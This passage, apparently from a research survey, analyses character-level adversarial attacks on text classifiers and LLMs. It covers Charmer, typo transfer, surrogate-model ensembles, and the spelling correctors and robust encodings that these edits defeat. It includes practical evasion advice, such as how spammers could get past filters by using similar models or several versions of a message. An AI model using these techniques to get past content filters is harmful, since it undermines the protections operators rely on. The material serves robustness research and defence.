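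*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports the least favourable figure. It used 14 attack methods to build a reliable set of adversarial examples for SST-2, MNLI, QNLI, RTE and a duplicate-question task. At least four of five annotators agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the generated examples. The other 90% include texts whose meaning had changed and texts that were merely ambiguous. Two dissenting annotators were enough to reject a text, so this test was much stricter than the one by Dyrmishi and colleagues, and the 90% is not an estimate of how often attacks reverse the meaning.

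Wang and colleagues also used TextBugger as their source of typos. Of the 2,546 examples with altered words in their final set, 933 came from TextBugger, more than from any of the other four attacks of this kind. This is some weak evidence that character edits preserve meaning. But an example also had to fool several models and change no more than 15% of the words, and the count depends on how many examples each attack produced.

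### When one character changes the meaning

Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that token-level attacks fail to preserve meaning and that character-level attacks, including Charmer, preserve it. They cite studies with human readers for the first claim but rely on Levenshtein distance and USE similarity for the second. Their main experiments include no human test.

Morris and colleagues make the claim more carefully, writing that misspellings preserve meaning as long as readers can correct them. Whether they can do so depends on the word the edit produces, as these examples from the comparison by Abad Rocamora and colleagues show. The last column is an interpretation, not a test result.

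| Attack | Before | After | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | came into force | came into for$ce | "force" |
| Charmer | for the most part | for the most p4art | "part" |
| Charmer | everyone really likes | everyone really Yikes | "likes", or an expression of alarm |
| Charmer | not able to be searched | Got able to be searched | the opposite of the original |
| Pruthi and colleagues | everyone really likes | everyone really lies | a different verb |
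| Pruthi and colleagues | enjoy seeing someone | enjoy sewing someone | "seeing", after some thought |

No English word is spelled "for$ce", so a reader knows something is wrong and looks for the nearest word that fits. "Got" and "lies" are real words, so a reader may assume they were intended, especially without the original for comparison.

The edit to "not" is the most serious because it removes a negation. The original sentence says that articles on a website can't be searched, while the altered one seems to say that they have become searchable. Reversing the meaning of the second sentence in an MNLI pair can also reverse the correct answer. BERT changed its answer, and the new one may well be correct for the altered text. Charmer's 100% success rate on MNLI still includes this text as a success.

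"Yikes" in "everyone really Yikes the newest benefits" is harder to judge. The sentence needs a verb there, so many readers would probably recover "likes", but others might take it as a joking way to express dislike. A survey could settle the question by asking people for the label without showing them the original.

The printed examples give a rough idea of how common such cases are. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show the first three correctly classified texts from each dataset, so they didn't pick the most flattering ones. In the nine texts from SST-2, QNLI and RTE, none of Charmer's edits appears to change the right answer. They include "no$an" for the name "nolan", "biggeAt" for "biggest" and "accidentS" for "accident". Of the three MNLI texts, one loses its negation, one contains "Yikes" and one has a harmless edit. Twelve texts are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that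 the claim holds for most of Charmer's edits and fails for some.

The risk also depends on the task. A film review usually contains several clues to the writer's opinion, so someone who reads "%harming" as "harming" still sees that the journey was "affecting". In a sentence-pair task, the answer may depend on one short word, such as "not", "no" or "all", which a single edit is enough to destroy.

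### Rules based on reading research

An attack can keep words readable by limiting which characters it changes. Pruthi and colleagues protected short words and the first and last letters of longer ones. Abad Rocamora and colleagues connect such rules with research on reading, citing Graham Rawlinson's 1976 Nottingham University thesis on the importance of letter position in word recognition and M. Davis's 2003 summary of the evidence on scrambled letters. Eger and Benz also used human reading ability as a guide when choosing attacks for their catalogue.

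The rule on short words would have left "not" unchanged. But the rules don't stop an edit from producing another real word. The attack by Pruthi and colleagues deleted an inner letter from "likes" to get "lies", and replaced an inner letter of "seeing" with its neighbour on the keyboard to get "sewing". Checking each edited word against a dictionary would catch these cases, but it would also reject real-word typos that readers easily correct from context.

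Abad Rocamora and colleagues give another reason for considering the rules too strict. They argue that changing the meaning of a single word is acceptable in an attack on a sentence classifier if the whole sentence keeps its meaning. This is a reasonable defence of an edit to a name in a film review, where the name has no bearing on the sentiment, but it fails for "Got able", where the altered word determined the meaning of the sentence.

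### Noticing an edit and understanding the text

Dyrmishi and colleagues left character-level attacks out of their survey because they considered the edits easy for people to detect and for spelling and grammar checkers to reverse. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that token-level attacks are not imperceptible, then offer character edits as a "practical solution to imperceptibility". They define an imperceptible attack as one that neither changes a person's answer nor makes the person suspect an attack. Charmer's edits often leave a person's answer unchanged, but a percent sign in the middle of a review risks making the reader suspect an attack.

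How well an attacker needs to hide the changes depends on the situation. Morris and colleagues point out that a sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework might look suspicious in an academic paper. They also mention people who download an illegally shared document, knowing it was altered to avoid detection, and don't mind as long as they can read it. In that case, the attacker only needs to preserve the meaning. Someone faking a message from a bank also needs the reader to trust it, and strange symbols would make that harder.

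Homoglyphs and invisible characters can meet both conditions, since the text may look exactly as it did before. They are therefore the strongest examples of character edits that preserve meaning. But Charmer's alphabets excluded most of them, so its results provide little evidence about attacks that readers can't see.

Some character-level attacks have been tested on people. In their review of earlier work, Dyrmishi and colleagues list 297 participants for TextBugger, three for HotFlip, an unstated number for the attack by Pruthi and colleagues, and none for DeepWordBug. The TextBugger study tested whether people noticed altered words, but not whether whole sentences seemed natural. TextBugger also replaces whole words, so its results don't isolate the effect of misspellings.

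### What Levenshtein distance misses

Levenshtein distance is exact and easy to calculate, and it doesn't rely on a language model, which a strange spelling might confuse. A low limit on the distance also guarantees that most of the text stays unchanged.

Edit distance counts every edit equally, regardless of its effect on meaning. Changing "not" to "now" counts as one edit, while replacing "film" with its synonym "movie" counts as five. Changing a digit can alter a date or a price, but it counts the same as doubling a letter in a word readers would still understand or substituting a homoglyph they wouldn't notice.

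A model should change its answer when a one-character edit changes the right answer, so a model that is always right can't be 1-robust at every text. Suppose two sentences are identical except that one has "not" where the other has "now", and they have different right answers. They are at distance 1, so a model that is 1-robust at the first sentence must give both the same answer and get one of them wrong.

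Researchers could repair the definition by counting only nearby texts with the same right answer. A person or a program would then have to identify those texts, and the definition would lose the precision that makes it attractive.

### What USE similarity measures

The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) converts a sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers. USE similarity is the cosine of the angle between two sentences' vectors, so vectors that point in the same direction score 1. The encoder learned from ordinary text to place sentences with related meanings close together.

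Some evidence suggests that such scores are useful. Morris and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.782 between USE similarity and the reference ratings in a standard test of sentence similarity. In *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a similarity score computed from sentence vectors generally agreed with people's judgments of adversarial examples. BLEU, which measures overlapping words, did worse. It gave high scores to HotFlip's altered reviews, although people considered them poor paraphrases.

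Charmer had the highest or second-highest similarity in eight of the ten cases in the main comparison, which covered five datasets and two models. On SST-2 with BERT, its texts averaged 0.90, compared with 0.82 for TextFooler. TextBugger scored slightly higher, at 0.91, but fooled BERT much less often.

Similarity scores measure meaning less well than these results suggest. BAE and TextFooler have almost the same USE similarity on SST-2, 0.83 and 0.82, and BERT-Attack scores higher, at 0.87. Yet the readers surveyed by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave the right sentiment for 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, 71.1% of BERT-Attack's and 55.4% of BAE's. The two studies used different texts and classifiers, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Even so, no one could have told from USE similarity that BAE's substitutions were so much worse.

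A word substitution can reverse a sentence's meaning and still score high on similarity, because the two sentences share their topic and most of their words. For example, "charming" and "dark" can both describe a film and appear in similar contexts. TextFooler also rejects candidates with low USE similarity during its search, so its final texts have already passed the test that researchers later use to assess them.

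The length of the text also affects the similarity score. Charmer made an average of 1.14 edits to the short MNLI sentences, and their similarity to the originals was 0.85. It made an average of 3.68 edits to the much longer AG-News items, but their similarity was 0.95. Each edit affected a smaller part of the longer texts, so the higher score isn't evidence that they preserved their meaning better.

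Misspellings seem to lower the similarity score even when the meaning stays the same. On MNLI, DeepWordBug changed 2.30 characters on average and scored 0.75, while TextFooler replaced whole words and scored 0.82. The encoder is itself a language model, so typos can cause it to make errors, just as they can with the classifier. DeepWordBug changed "often affecting" to "otfen affceting", which most people could probably still read. TextFooler's "often afflicts" is spelled correctly but means something else.

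The encoder tends to underrate misspelled texts that people understand and to overrate fluent texts whose meaning has changed. Both errors make character-level attacks look worse by comparison. Charmer's high scores are therefore somewhat more impressive than they look, though they can't show that a particular edit preserved the meaning.

It would also be wrong to apply the 0.98 limit from Morris and colleagues to Charmer's texts. Nearly all of the averages for those texts would fall below the limit, but Morris and colleagues tuned it by asking people about synonym substitutions. A limit for misspellings would need its own survey.

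### Why perplexity misleads

A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 137 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 137 equally likely tokens. Low values mean that the model assigned high probability to the tokens in the text.

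Abad Rocamora and colleagues illustrate the problem with three sentences, which they scored with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

| Sentence | Perplexity | Same meaning as the first? |
|---|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 | – |
| This film is bad | 237.38 | No |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 | Yes |

"This film is bad" is much closer in perplexity to "this film is good" than "this film is goodd" is, even though it means the opposite. This is because "bad" is a common word that often follows "this film is", while "goodd" is rare in any context. Perplexity measures how fluent a text is without comparing it to the original, so it cannot show whether the meaning has changed.

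An attack designed for low perplexity can therefore produce fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. TextGrad's search includes a term that favours fluent replacements, and on SST-2 its output had lower perplexity than TextFooler's. In the MNLI example about the newest benefits, however, it replaced "likes" with "hates", which kept the sentence fluent but reversed its meaning.

The measurements by Abad Rocamora and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that token-level attacks have lower perplexity than character-level ones. It holds for most attacks on SST-2, where the token-level BERT-Attack and TextFooler scored 347 and 539, and the character-level Charmer and DeepWordBug scored 569 and 700. On AG-News, however, Charmer scored 161, well below TextFooler's 334 and TextGrad's 298. A few typos in a long news item raise the average perplexity less than dozens of awkward substitutions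 do, so perplexity, like USE similarity, partly reflects how much of the text an attack has changed.

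## Why an attack on one model often fails on another

Charmer needs roughly 2,000 queries to attack a short review. An attacker who can't send the target that many has to use a transfer attack instead. To measure how often such attacks work, Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer against one of their fine-tuned classifiers and gave the resulting texts unchanged to the others. They did the same with TextFooler, which replaces whole words.

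The highest transfer success rate was 55.48%, when texts that Charmer had altered to fool BERT were tested on RoBERTa on the sentence-pair task MNLI. Charmer's direct attacks on RoBERTa succeeded every time on that task. On AG-News, no combination of attack, source model and target model exceeded 9.77%, although Charmer's direct attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the items.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues saw no clear difference in how well the character-level attack and TextFooler transferred. TextFooler inserts correctly spelled words, so the strange fragments that misspellings produce can explain at most part of the failure. The researchers measured the problem and called it an interesting direction for research, but they didn't test any cause.

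### Why the dataset matters

The gap between MNLI and AG-News may arise because models are easier to fool on MNLI. There, Charmer needed an average of 1.14 edits to fool BERT and 1.17 to fool RoBERTa, so one edit was enough for nearly every sentence on both models. DeepWordBug, which puts random typos into important words, fooled RoBERTa on 78.41% of MNLI sentences with fewer than three character edits on average. If so many different typos can fool a model, a typo chosen for another model has a good chance of fooling it too. On AG-News, DeepWordBug succeeded on only 56.81% of the items, despite making 11.81 edits on average.

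The MNLI figure may also include texts whose correct answer changed when they were edited, such as the sentence in which Charmer replaced "not" with "Got". Such texts transfer well because a target model that reads them correctly should change its answer. The transfer test doesn't separate these correct changes from real errors, so 55.48% may overstate how well adversarial examples transfer.

### Edits fitted to the source model

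Charmer stops as soon as the source model makes an error. Suppose an edit lowers the source's probability for the right answer to 0.49 in a two-class task. The search ends there, even if another model still gives the right answer a probability of 0.60. One more edit might have fooled both models, but Charmer never makes it. TextFooler also stops at its first success, so this explanation fits both attacks.

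The chosen edit may also fit the source model too closely. An edit that beats more than a thousand other candidates probably does so partly because of some peculiarity of that model. On a model without that peculiarity, it may do no more harm than any other typo in the same word.

Both ideas are conjectures about Charmer. They resemble a finding from research on images, where an attack often overfits to the weaknesses of the model used to build it. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, describe this overfitting and test a remedy for text.

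### The same misspelling in two tokenizers

Two models can receive different tokens from the same altered text. In one example from RTE, Charmer replaced the full stop in "Christopher Reeve had an accident." with a capital S, which produced "accidentS". The version of BERT it attacked lowercases text before splitting it, so BERT received "accidents", an ordinary plural, and changed its answer. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps capitals and would probably split the same string into "accident" and "S", which might have a different effect.

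BERT and RoBERTa have different tokenizers, but they also differ in their training data and training procedure, so how much the tokenizers contribute to the failed transfers is unknown. To measure this, researchers would have to train two models that differed only in their tokenizers and test each one on texts altered to fool the other.

### A comparison of 63 models

Yuan and colleagues came closer to such an experiment, although their attacks replaced words. They trained 60 networks of older kinds, which were convolutional networks (CNNs), which look for short patterns in a text, and two varieties of LSTM, which process it in sequence. The networks had between one and six layers and took words, characters or both as input. Those that used words started from random word vectors or from one of three published sets. The study also included BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, for a total of 63 models.

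The researchers used two attacks, PWWS and GA, on each model, with 1,000 texts from AG-News and 1,000 from MR, a set of film reviews. PWWS greedily replaces words with synonyms, while GA keeps a population of altered texts and combines the best of them. The researchers then drew 500 at random from the texts that fooled each source model and gave them to every other model.

Some models are easier to fool than others, whichever model the adversarial texts were built on, so the researchers trained a second copy of each model from a different random start and used the transfer rate between the two copies as a baseline. If texts built on one copy fool the other 60% of the time, and texts built on a different model fool it 50% of the time, the difference between the models has lowered the transfer rate by 10 percentage points. The researchers varied one feature at a time to estimate how much changing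 each feature lowered the rate on average.

| Feature that differs | AG-News, PWWS | MR, PWWS | AG-News, GA | MR, GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Tokenization ranked first in all four comparisons, and the other features always followed in the same order. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the attack. With GA, even a different form of tokenization led to a drop of less than five points.

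A published example suggests why tokenization matters even for correctly spelled synonyms. The researchers replaced "Storage" in a headline about the company HP and measured how much each replacement changed the log-probability of the correct class. In each of the twelve word-level networks shown, five rare replacements, including "entrepot" and "storehouse", had exactly the same effect, probably because they were missing from the networks' dictionaries and all became the same unknown-word vector. In one character-level network, the effects of these five ranged from 0.02 to 0.23. An attacker using one of the word-level networks as the source could not have told them apart.

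The result is weaker evidence about transfer between BERT and RoBERTa. Only the three models of the BERT family used word pieces, and they also had a different architecture and much more pre-training than the other networks. The tokenizer comparison is therefore mainly between models that take whole words and models that take letters. The word-piece tokenizers of BERT and RoBERTa are much more alike, so an attack could lose far less of its effect when moved from one model to the other.

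Attacks also transferred better from the BERT family to LSTMs than in the other direction. On AG-News with PWWS, texts built on the BERT family fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time, while texts built on LSTMs fooled the BERT family 19.0% of the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the BERT family spreads its reliance over more words. In the HP headline, most of the older networks depended on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", so changing one of these words had a large effect. This explanation is plausible, but a single headline isn't enough to establish it.

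Yuan and colleagues found an average transfer rate of 39.6% within the BERT family, about four times the highest rate that Abad Rocamora and colleagues found on AG-News. The average seems to include transfers between two copies of the same model, which would raise it. The studies also used different attacks, and Yuan and colleagues tested transfer only with texts that had fooled the source model. These differences may explain the gap, but it still shows that a single transfer rate is limited evidence about a pair of models.

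### Edits that work on several models

An attacker can try to avoid overfitting to one model by searching for edits that fool several at once. Yuan and colleagues averaged the scores of a group of models, called an ensemble, and attacked the average. An edit that exploits a weakness of only one model then has less influence on the search.

To choose the members, the researchers used the transfer rates they had already measured. Let r(s, t, a) be the share of texts built on source s with attack a that fool target t. They rated an ensemble S against a pool of targets T as follows:

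f(S) = (1/|T|) × Σ over t in T of [max over s in S, s ≠ t, of (min over a of r(s, t, a))]

For each target, the formula takes each member's transfer rate with its less successful attack and keeps the highest of these rates. The ensemble's rating is the average of the highest rates over all targets. A good ensemble therefore doesn't need members that transfer well to every target, as long as each target has at least one member that transfers well to it.

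There are too many possible ensembles to test them all, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It starts with random ensembles, merges two that score well, draws a new ensemble from the merged set and sometimes swaps one member for another model. For the AG-News dataset and the PWWS attack, the best six-member ensemble it found had three word-level networks, two networks that used both words and letters, and RoBERTa.

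Texts built on ensembles transferred clearly better than texts built on single models, sometimes at a higher rate than the average between two copies of the same model. The algorithm usually picked better ensembles than a senior researcher did by hand, and adding more than six models improved transfer little. These results are direct evidence that less specific edits transfer better, but they cover only word replacements.

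Yuan and colleagues then used an ensemble to derive general replacement rules. For every word in the training texts, they tried its synonyms, measured how far each shifted the ensemble's scores away from the right class, and averaged the shifts over all occurrences of the word. To attack a new text, they applied the strongest rules, changing up to 30% of the words. The attack needed no queries to the target. The table shows the success rates on BERT, with the average number of queries in brackets.

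| Attack on BERT | AG-News | MR |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement rules | 33.0% (0) | 58.3% (0) |
| PWWS | 33.2% (178) | 78.5% (98) |
| GA | 65.5% (498) | 92.8% (167) |

The rules did as well as a direct PWWS attack on AG-News but worse on the film reviews, and GA beat them on both. On a third task, a set of sentence pairs called SNLI, the rules fooled XLNet, a model not used to make them, 68.4% of the time. TextFooler needed about 24 queries per text to reach 67.7%.

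The rules work partly because different models learn the same coincidences from the same data. In the MR training reviews, "flaws" was much more strongly associated with positive reviews than "flaw". Changing "flaws" to "flaw" can therefore push any model trained on those reviews towards "negative", although the meaning hardly changes. The researchers also derived rules from such word counts alone, without using any model, and these rules fooled BERT on 19.7% of AG-News items.

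A string such as "%harming" probably never occurs in the training reviews, so nothing in those reviews would lead different models to make the same mistake with it. If this is right, word replacements should transfer better than typos. But TextFooler transferred no better than Charmer, so either the shared coincidences contribute little to TextFooler's successes or its early stopping cancels the advantage.

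*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) also tested attacks that don't depend on the details of one sentence. These attacks, called triggers, are short phrases that an attacker can add to any text. Triggers built on an LSTM lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier by 14% to 51%. Its accuracy on unchanged reviews was above 91%. Triggers built on one film-review dataset also lowered accuracy by 18% to 34% for an LSTM trained on another.

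### Typos that fooled larger models

The main evidence that typos can transfer between models comes from Gan, Zhao and colleagues' *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024). They used Mistral-7B, an open chat model with about seven billion parameters, to alter test questions, then gave the altered questions to larger models. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from BBH and MMLU, two broader tests of reasoning and knowledge.

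Their attack differs from Charmer in several ways. It uses gradients to find the most influential words, then samples four common kinds of typing error in them: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter and an extra space. From each batch of altered questions, it keeps the one that most raises the probability of the sentence "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." It repeats this process one, two, four or eight times without checking whether Mistral's answer has become wrong.

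The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent. The last column gives the drop in accuracy after eight edits as a share of the original accuracy, which makes it easier to compare with an attack success rate.

| Model | No edits | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (source) | 43.7 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 | 56% |
| Vicuna-13B | 33.4 | 32.4 | 30.8 | 26.2 | 24.3 | 27% |
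| Vicuna-33B | 38.2 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 26.4 | 22.5 | 41% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 68.5 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 22% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 72 | 68 | 66 | 62 | 58 | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 84 | 81 | 8% |

Typos chosen to attack Mistral also reduced Vicuna-33B's accuracy more than random typos did. In a control experiment, four random typos lowered Vicuna-33B's average accuracy on the three tests by 0.6 percentage points, while four typos chosen on Mistral lowered it by 9.7.

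The figures for ChatGPT and GPT-4 are less certain because Gan and colleagues tested them on only 100 questions per dataset to save money. With eight edits, GPT-4's accuracy fell by seven points on GSM8K and by four on BBH and MMLU, though they conclude that typos barely affect a model with human-like comprehension. GPT-4 still solved 81% of the mathematics problems, which suggests that the typos rarely made questions unanswerable.

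Gan and colleagues describe the transferability as "remarkable", but much of the contrast with the Charmer results comes from how the two papers report their findings. With eight edits, the larger models lost between 8% and 41% of their original accuracy on GSM8K, which is within the range that Abad Rocamora and colleagues considered poor. These percentages aren't exact success rates, because a typo can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, but they are close enough for this comparison.

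Relative to their effect on the source model, however, the typos transferred better than Charmer's texts. At eight edits, Vicuna-33B lost 15.7 points, about 64% of the 24.5 points lost by Mistral, the source model. Charmer's AG-News texts fooled nearly every source model but fooled other models at most about a tenth of the time.

### Larger budgets or less specific edits

Larger edit budgets seem to explain at most part of this difference. More typos did more harm to every target, but they also did more harm to Mistral, so beyond the first few edits the attack grew stronger without transferring better. Vicuna-33B's loss on GSM8K was 57% of Mistral's at one edit, 67% at two, 71% at four and 64% at eight. For Mixtral, the share rose from 35% at one edit to 69% at two and then fell slightly.

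The AG-News results also suggest that the size of the edit alone does not explain poor transfer. Against BERT, TextFooler changed about fourteen times as many characters per item as Charmer, yet neither attack's texts transferred more than 9.77% of the time. Both attacks stop at the first success, so even a heavily altered text may be only just past the source model's decision boundary.

Gan and colleagues' attack is less closely fitted to its source model. It doesn't stop at the decision boundary, it samples ordinary typing errors instead of trying every character, and it targets a general refusal instead of a particular wrong answer. Together with the gains from ensembles, this makes less specific edits the better explanation. But the tasks also differ, since a model that solves a mathematics problem in several steps can make an error in any of them, while a classifier makes one choice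 among a few labels.

Researchers could test whether early stopping limits transfer by letting Charmer keep editing after the source model's first error, up to a fixed number of edits, and then measuring transfer again. If the success rate on AG-News rose sharply, early stopping would be an important cause of poor transfer. If it stayed low, the choice of edits or the differences between models would matter more. Neither paper includes this experiment.

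Results for the large models also show that the tokenizer alone doesn't determine how robust a model is. Mixtral uses the same tokenizer as Mistral, but it lost a smaller share of its accuracy on GSM8K than either Vicuna model. ChatGPT lost more than twice as large a share as GPT-4, although they also share a tokenizer. In both cases, the model that was more accurate before the attack lost a smaller share. Parameter count is a poorer guide, since Vicuna-33B lost a larger share than Vicuna-13B.

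All the models in this experiment date from 2023. The pattern suggests that typos built using a small open model would do less harm to the much stronger models of 2026, but only a test on those models could confirm it.

### The attacker who cannot query the target

An attacker with only one try at a particular text can't rely on a transferred edit. Against an AG-News classifier like those in the Charmer test, it would fail at least nine times in ten. The attacker also wouldn't know which of several altered texts would work, because the source model's scores are a poor guide to the target's.

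The same rate could be good enough for a spammer. If 9% of a million altered messages pass a filter, 90,000 arrive. An attacker can also send several versions of one message. If each of ten versions had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 65% of the time. The real figure would be lower, since the filter is likely to block all ten versions of a message that it classifies as spam with great confidence.

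An attacker can improve these odds by choosing the source model carefully. Yuan and colleagues found that adversarial texts transferred best between copies of the same model trained from different random starts. If a company builds its classifier on a published model and the attacker knows which one, the attacker can train a similar classifier and use it as the source. Otherwise, the attacker can try an ensemble of models. Evidence from word-replacement attacks supports both methods, and it is reasonable to expect them to help with typos too, though probably not by the same amount.

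Hiding a model's scores and limiting repeated requests therefore make an attack like Charmer much harder, but they don't make the model more robust. The model still makes the errors that Charmer found, and an attacker with a leaked copy could search for them directly. Even without a copy, a spammer who can see which messages arrive learns the filter's decisions and can reuse the edits that worked.

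## Correcting the text before the model reads it

A program can undo an attacker's edits before the text reaches the model, for example by turning "chrming" back into "charming". Ordinary spell-checkers do this poorly. Pruthi and colleagues used After the Deadline, the best free checker they found, to correct film reviews before BERT classified them, and one edit chosen by the attacker still lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 67.0%. Researchers therefore designed correctors specifically to handle adversarial edits.

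### Recognizing misspelled words

The corrector by Pruthi and colleagues is a small neural network that reads a whole sentence and predicts the correct word at each position. It receives each word as its first letter, its last letter, and the number of times each letter appears in between. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" look identical in this form, so swapping two inner letters has no effect. To train the network, the researchers corrupted words in film reviews with swaps, deletions, insertions and neighbouring-key errors, and had it restore the originals.

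The network has a vocabulary of only 10,000 words and marks anything else as unknown. The researchers tried three ways of handling unknown words: passing the string on unchanged, replacing it with the neutral word "a", or using a second network with a vocabulary of 78,470 words, trained on a larger set of reviews. The table shows how often each version restored words wrongly when most longer words contained an error, and how accurate BERT was on the resulting text. All figures are percentages.

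| Corrector in front of BERT | Words wrong | Accuracy, no attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| After the Deadline | 11.2 | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Unknown words passed on | 10.2 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Second network | 6.9 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Unknown words become "a" | 10.6 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The version with the second network made the fewest mistakes, but replacing unknown words with "a" protected BERT slightly better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, which they measure by making n altered versions of a sentence, counting how many different inputs the classifier receives after correction, and dividing by n. For BERT, sensitivity was 30.3% when unknown words were left unchanged, 14.7% with the second network and 11.3% with "a". An attacker chooses the most damaging of the available outcomes, and a corrector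 that always makes the same mistake leaves fewer to choose from.

Using the neutral word lowers accuracy on texts full of names. When BERT had to decide whether the sentences in each of 200 pairs meant the same thing, its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 89% to 84% because the corrector changed names that were spelled correctly.

### One code for many spellings

*Robust Encodings* takes the idea of low sensitivity further. It maps words to shared codes rather than restoring the intended word, so most edits leave the model's input unchanged.

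The method assumes that an attacker can make one edit in each word, including swapping two neighbouring letters, but cannot change the first or last letter.

1. It takes the 100,000 most frequent words from a large collection of American English, keeping only those that also appear in a standard set of word vectors.
2. It links two words if a single edit to each can produce the same string. "At" and "aunt" are linked because both can become "aut".
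3. It groups linked words into clusters and uses the most frequent word in each cluster as the code.
4. It replaces every known word in a text with its code. A misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from, and a string that fits no known word becomes the blank that BERT uses for a hidden word.
5. BERT trains on the encoded texts and learns what the codes mean for the task.

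The difficult step is deciding which words to group. One enormous cluster would make every edit harmless but also make every sentence look the same. The method therefore looks for the clustering C with the highest value of

Φ(C) = γ × Fid(C) + (1 − γ) × Stab(C)

Stab (stability) is higher when an attacker can reach fewer codes from each word. Fid (fidelity) is higher when frequent words keep separate codes, and falls only a little when a rare word joins a common word's cluster. Both measures give frequent words more weight. The search starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair that raises Φ most, until no merge raises it. The researchers set γ to 0.3, which worked best on SST-2.

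The permitted attacks produce so few distinct encodings that a computer can check them all. "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions, and an average SST-2 review has about 10⁹⁷. But for 66% of the reviews, all permitted versions have the same encoding, and most of the others have only a handful of encodings to test. *Robust Encodings* could therefore report an exact robust accuracy of 80.7% on SST-2, the share of reviews that the model classifies correctly under every permitted attack. The word-recognition corrector had 53.2% accuracy against a limited search under the same rules, so its exact robust accuracy is at most 53.2%.

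Giving several words the same code lowers accuracy on unaltered text, from 93.8% for ordinary BERT to 83.1% on SST-2 and from 84.6% to 69.1% on MNLI. The drop is larger on MNLI probably because the answer in a sentence-pair task can depend on a single word that now shares a code with others.

### The Pruthi-Jones constraints

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested both defences with Charmer and found that their success depended heavily on restrictions on the attacker's edits. They collected these restrictions into five rules, the Pruthi-Jones constraints, which are the rules of the attack by Pruthi and colleagues without the keyboard rule. The attacker may not edit a word twice, change its first letter, change its last letter, edit words of fewer than four characters, or use characters other than lowercase English letters.

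These five rules are a fair summary of what the developers' tests of the two defences had in common, but neither test followed them exactly. Pruthi and colleagues also exempted very common words, and *Robust Encodings* allowed edits to three-letter words, such as "wis" for "was".

The researchers attacked BERT on SST-2 with each defence in place, first under all five rules and then without any. They also lifted one rule at a time while keeping the other four. The table shows the attack success rates.

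| Rules in force | Word recognition | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Repeated edits to a word allowed | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Short words allowed | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Last letter allowed | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| First letter allowed | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Other characters allowed | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The word-recognition corrector was already weak under all five rules. It classified 88.53% of the unaltered reviews correctly, and Charmer fooled it on 70.34% of those, which leaves a robust accuracy of about 26%. Undefended BERT had a robust accuracy of about 3% under the same rules. The corrector therefore helped, but far less than the 75% in its original one-edit test suggests. Charmer could make up to ten edits and used 2.08 on average.

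When Charmer followed all the rules, it succeeded against the robust encodings on only about 7 of 732 reviews (0.96%). Allowing edits to short words made no difference, which makes sense because the clusters already covered the inner letters of such words. But allowing spaces, digits, punctuation and accented letters raised the success rate to 98.09%, even though the other four rules still applied.

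Without any rules, the word-recognition corrector seems to have made BERT easier to fool. Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits with the corrector and 1.47 against BERT alone. The averages cover slightly different sets of reviews, because the two models classified different reviews correctly before the attack, but the corrector clearly gave no protection here.

### How "charming" became "cold running"

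A corrector can help an attack succeed by inserting the wrong words. In one successful attack, Charmer replaced the "a" in "charming" with a space, which turned the review into "it 's a ch rming and often affecting journey". The word-recognition corrector then changed "ch rming" to "cold running".

The corrector must return one word for every string between spaces, so it can't turn "ch" and "rming" back into "charming". It changed "rming" to "running", which has the same first and last letters, and "ch" to "cold", which matches only the first letter. The classifier then received a review with "cold running" in place of its main word of praise. The attacker found where to put the space by searching against the corrector and the classifier together.

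The corrector can also fail when an edit uses no forbidden character. In another review, Charmer changed "astounding" to "antounding", which obeys all five rules, and the corrector changed it to "annoying".

The robust encodings failed differently on the review about the journey. Charmer changed "charming" to "æharming" and split "affecting" and "journey" with spaces. No known word begins with "æ", so the encodings replaced "æharming" with a blank. They turned "aff ecting" into "adolf eating", and "journ ey" into a blank followed by "early". In other reviews, they also changed words that Charmer had left alone, such as "hope", which became "he". BERT was trained on such codes, so they do less damage than they appear to, but they help explain its lower accuracy on unaltered text.

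### Do the defences give false security?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that these defences give a false sense of robustness. Their results support that conclusion for anyone who wants protection against misspellings in general. A defence that fails when an attacker inserts a space or changes a first letter is of little use in a spam filter, because these edits are as easy as changing an inner letter. TextBugger was already inserting spaces in 2018.

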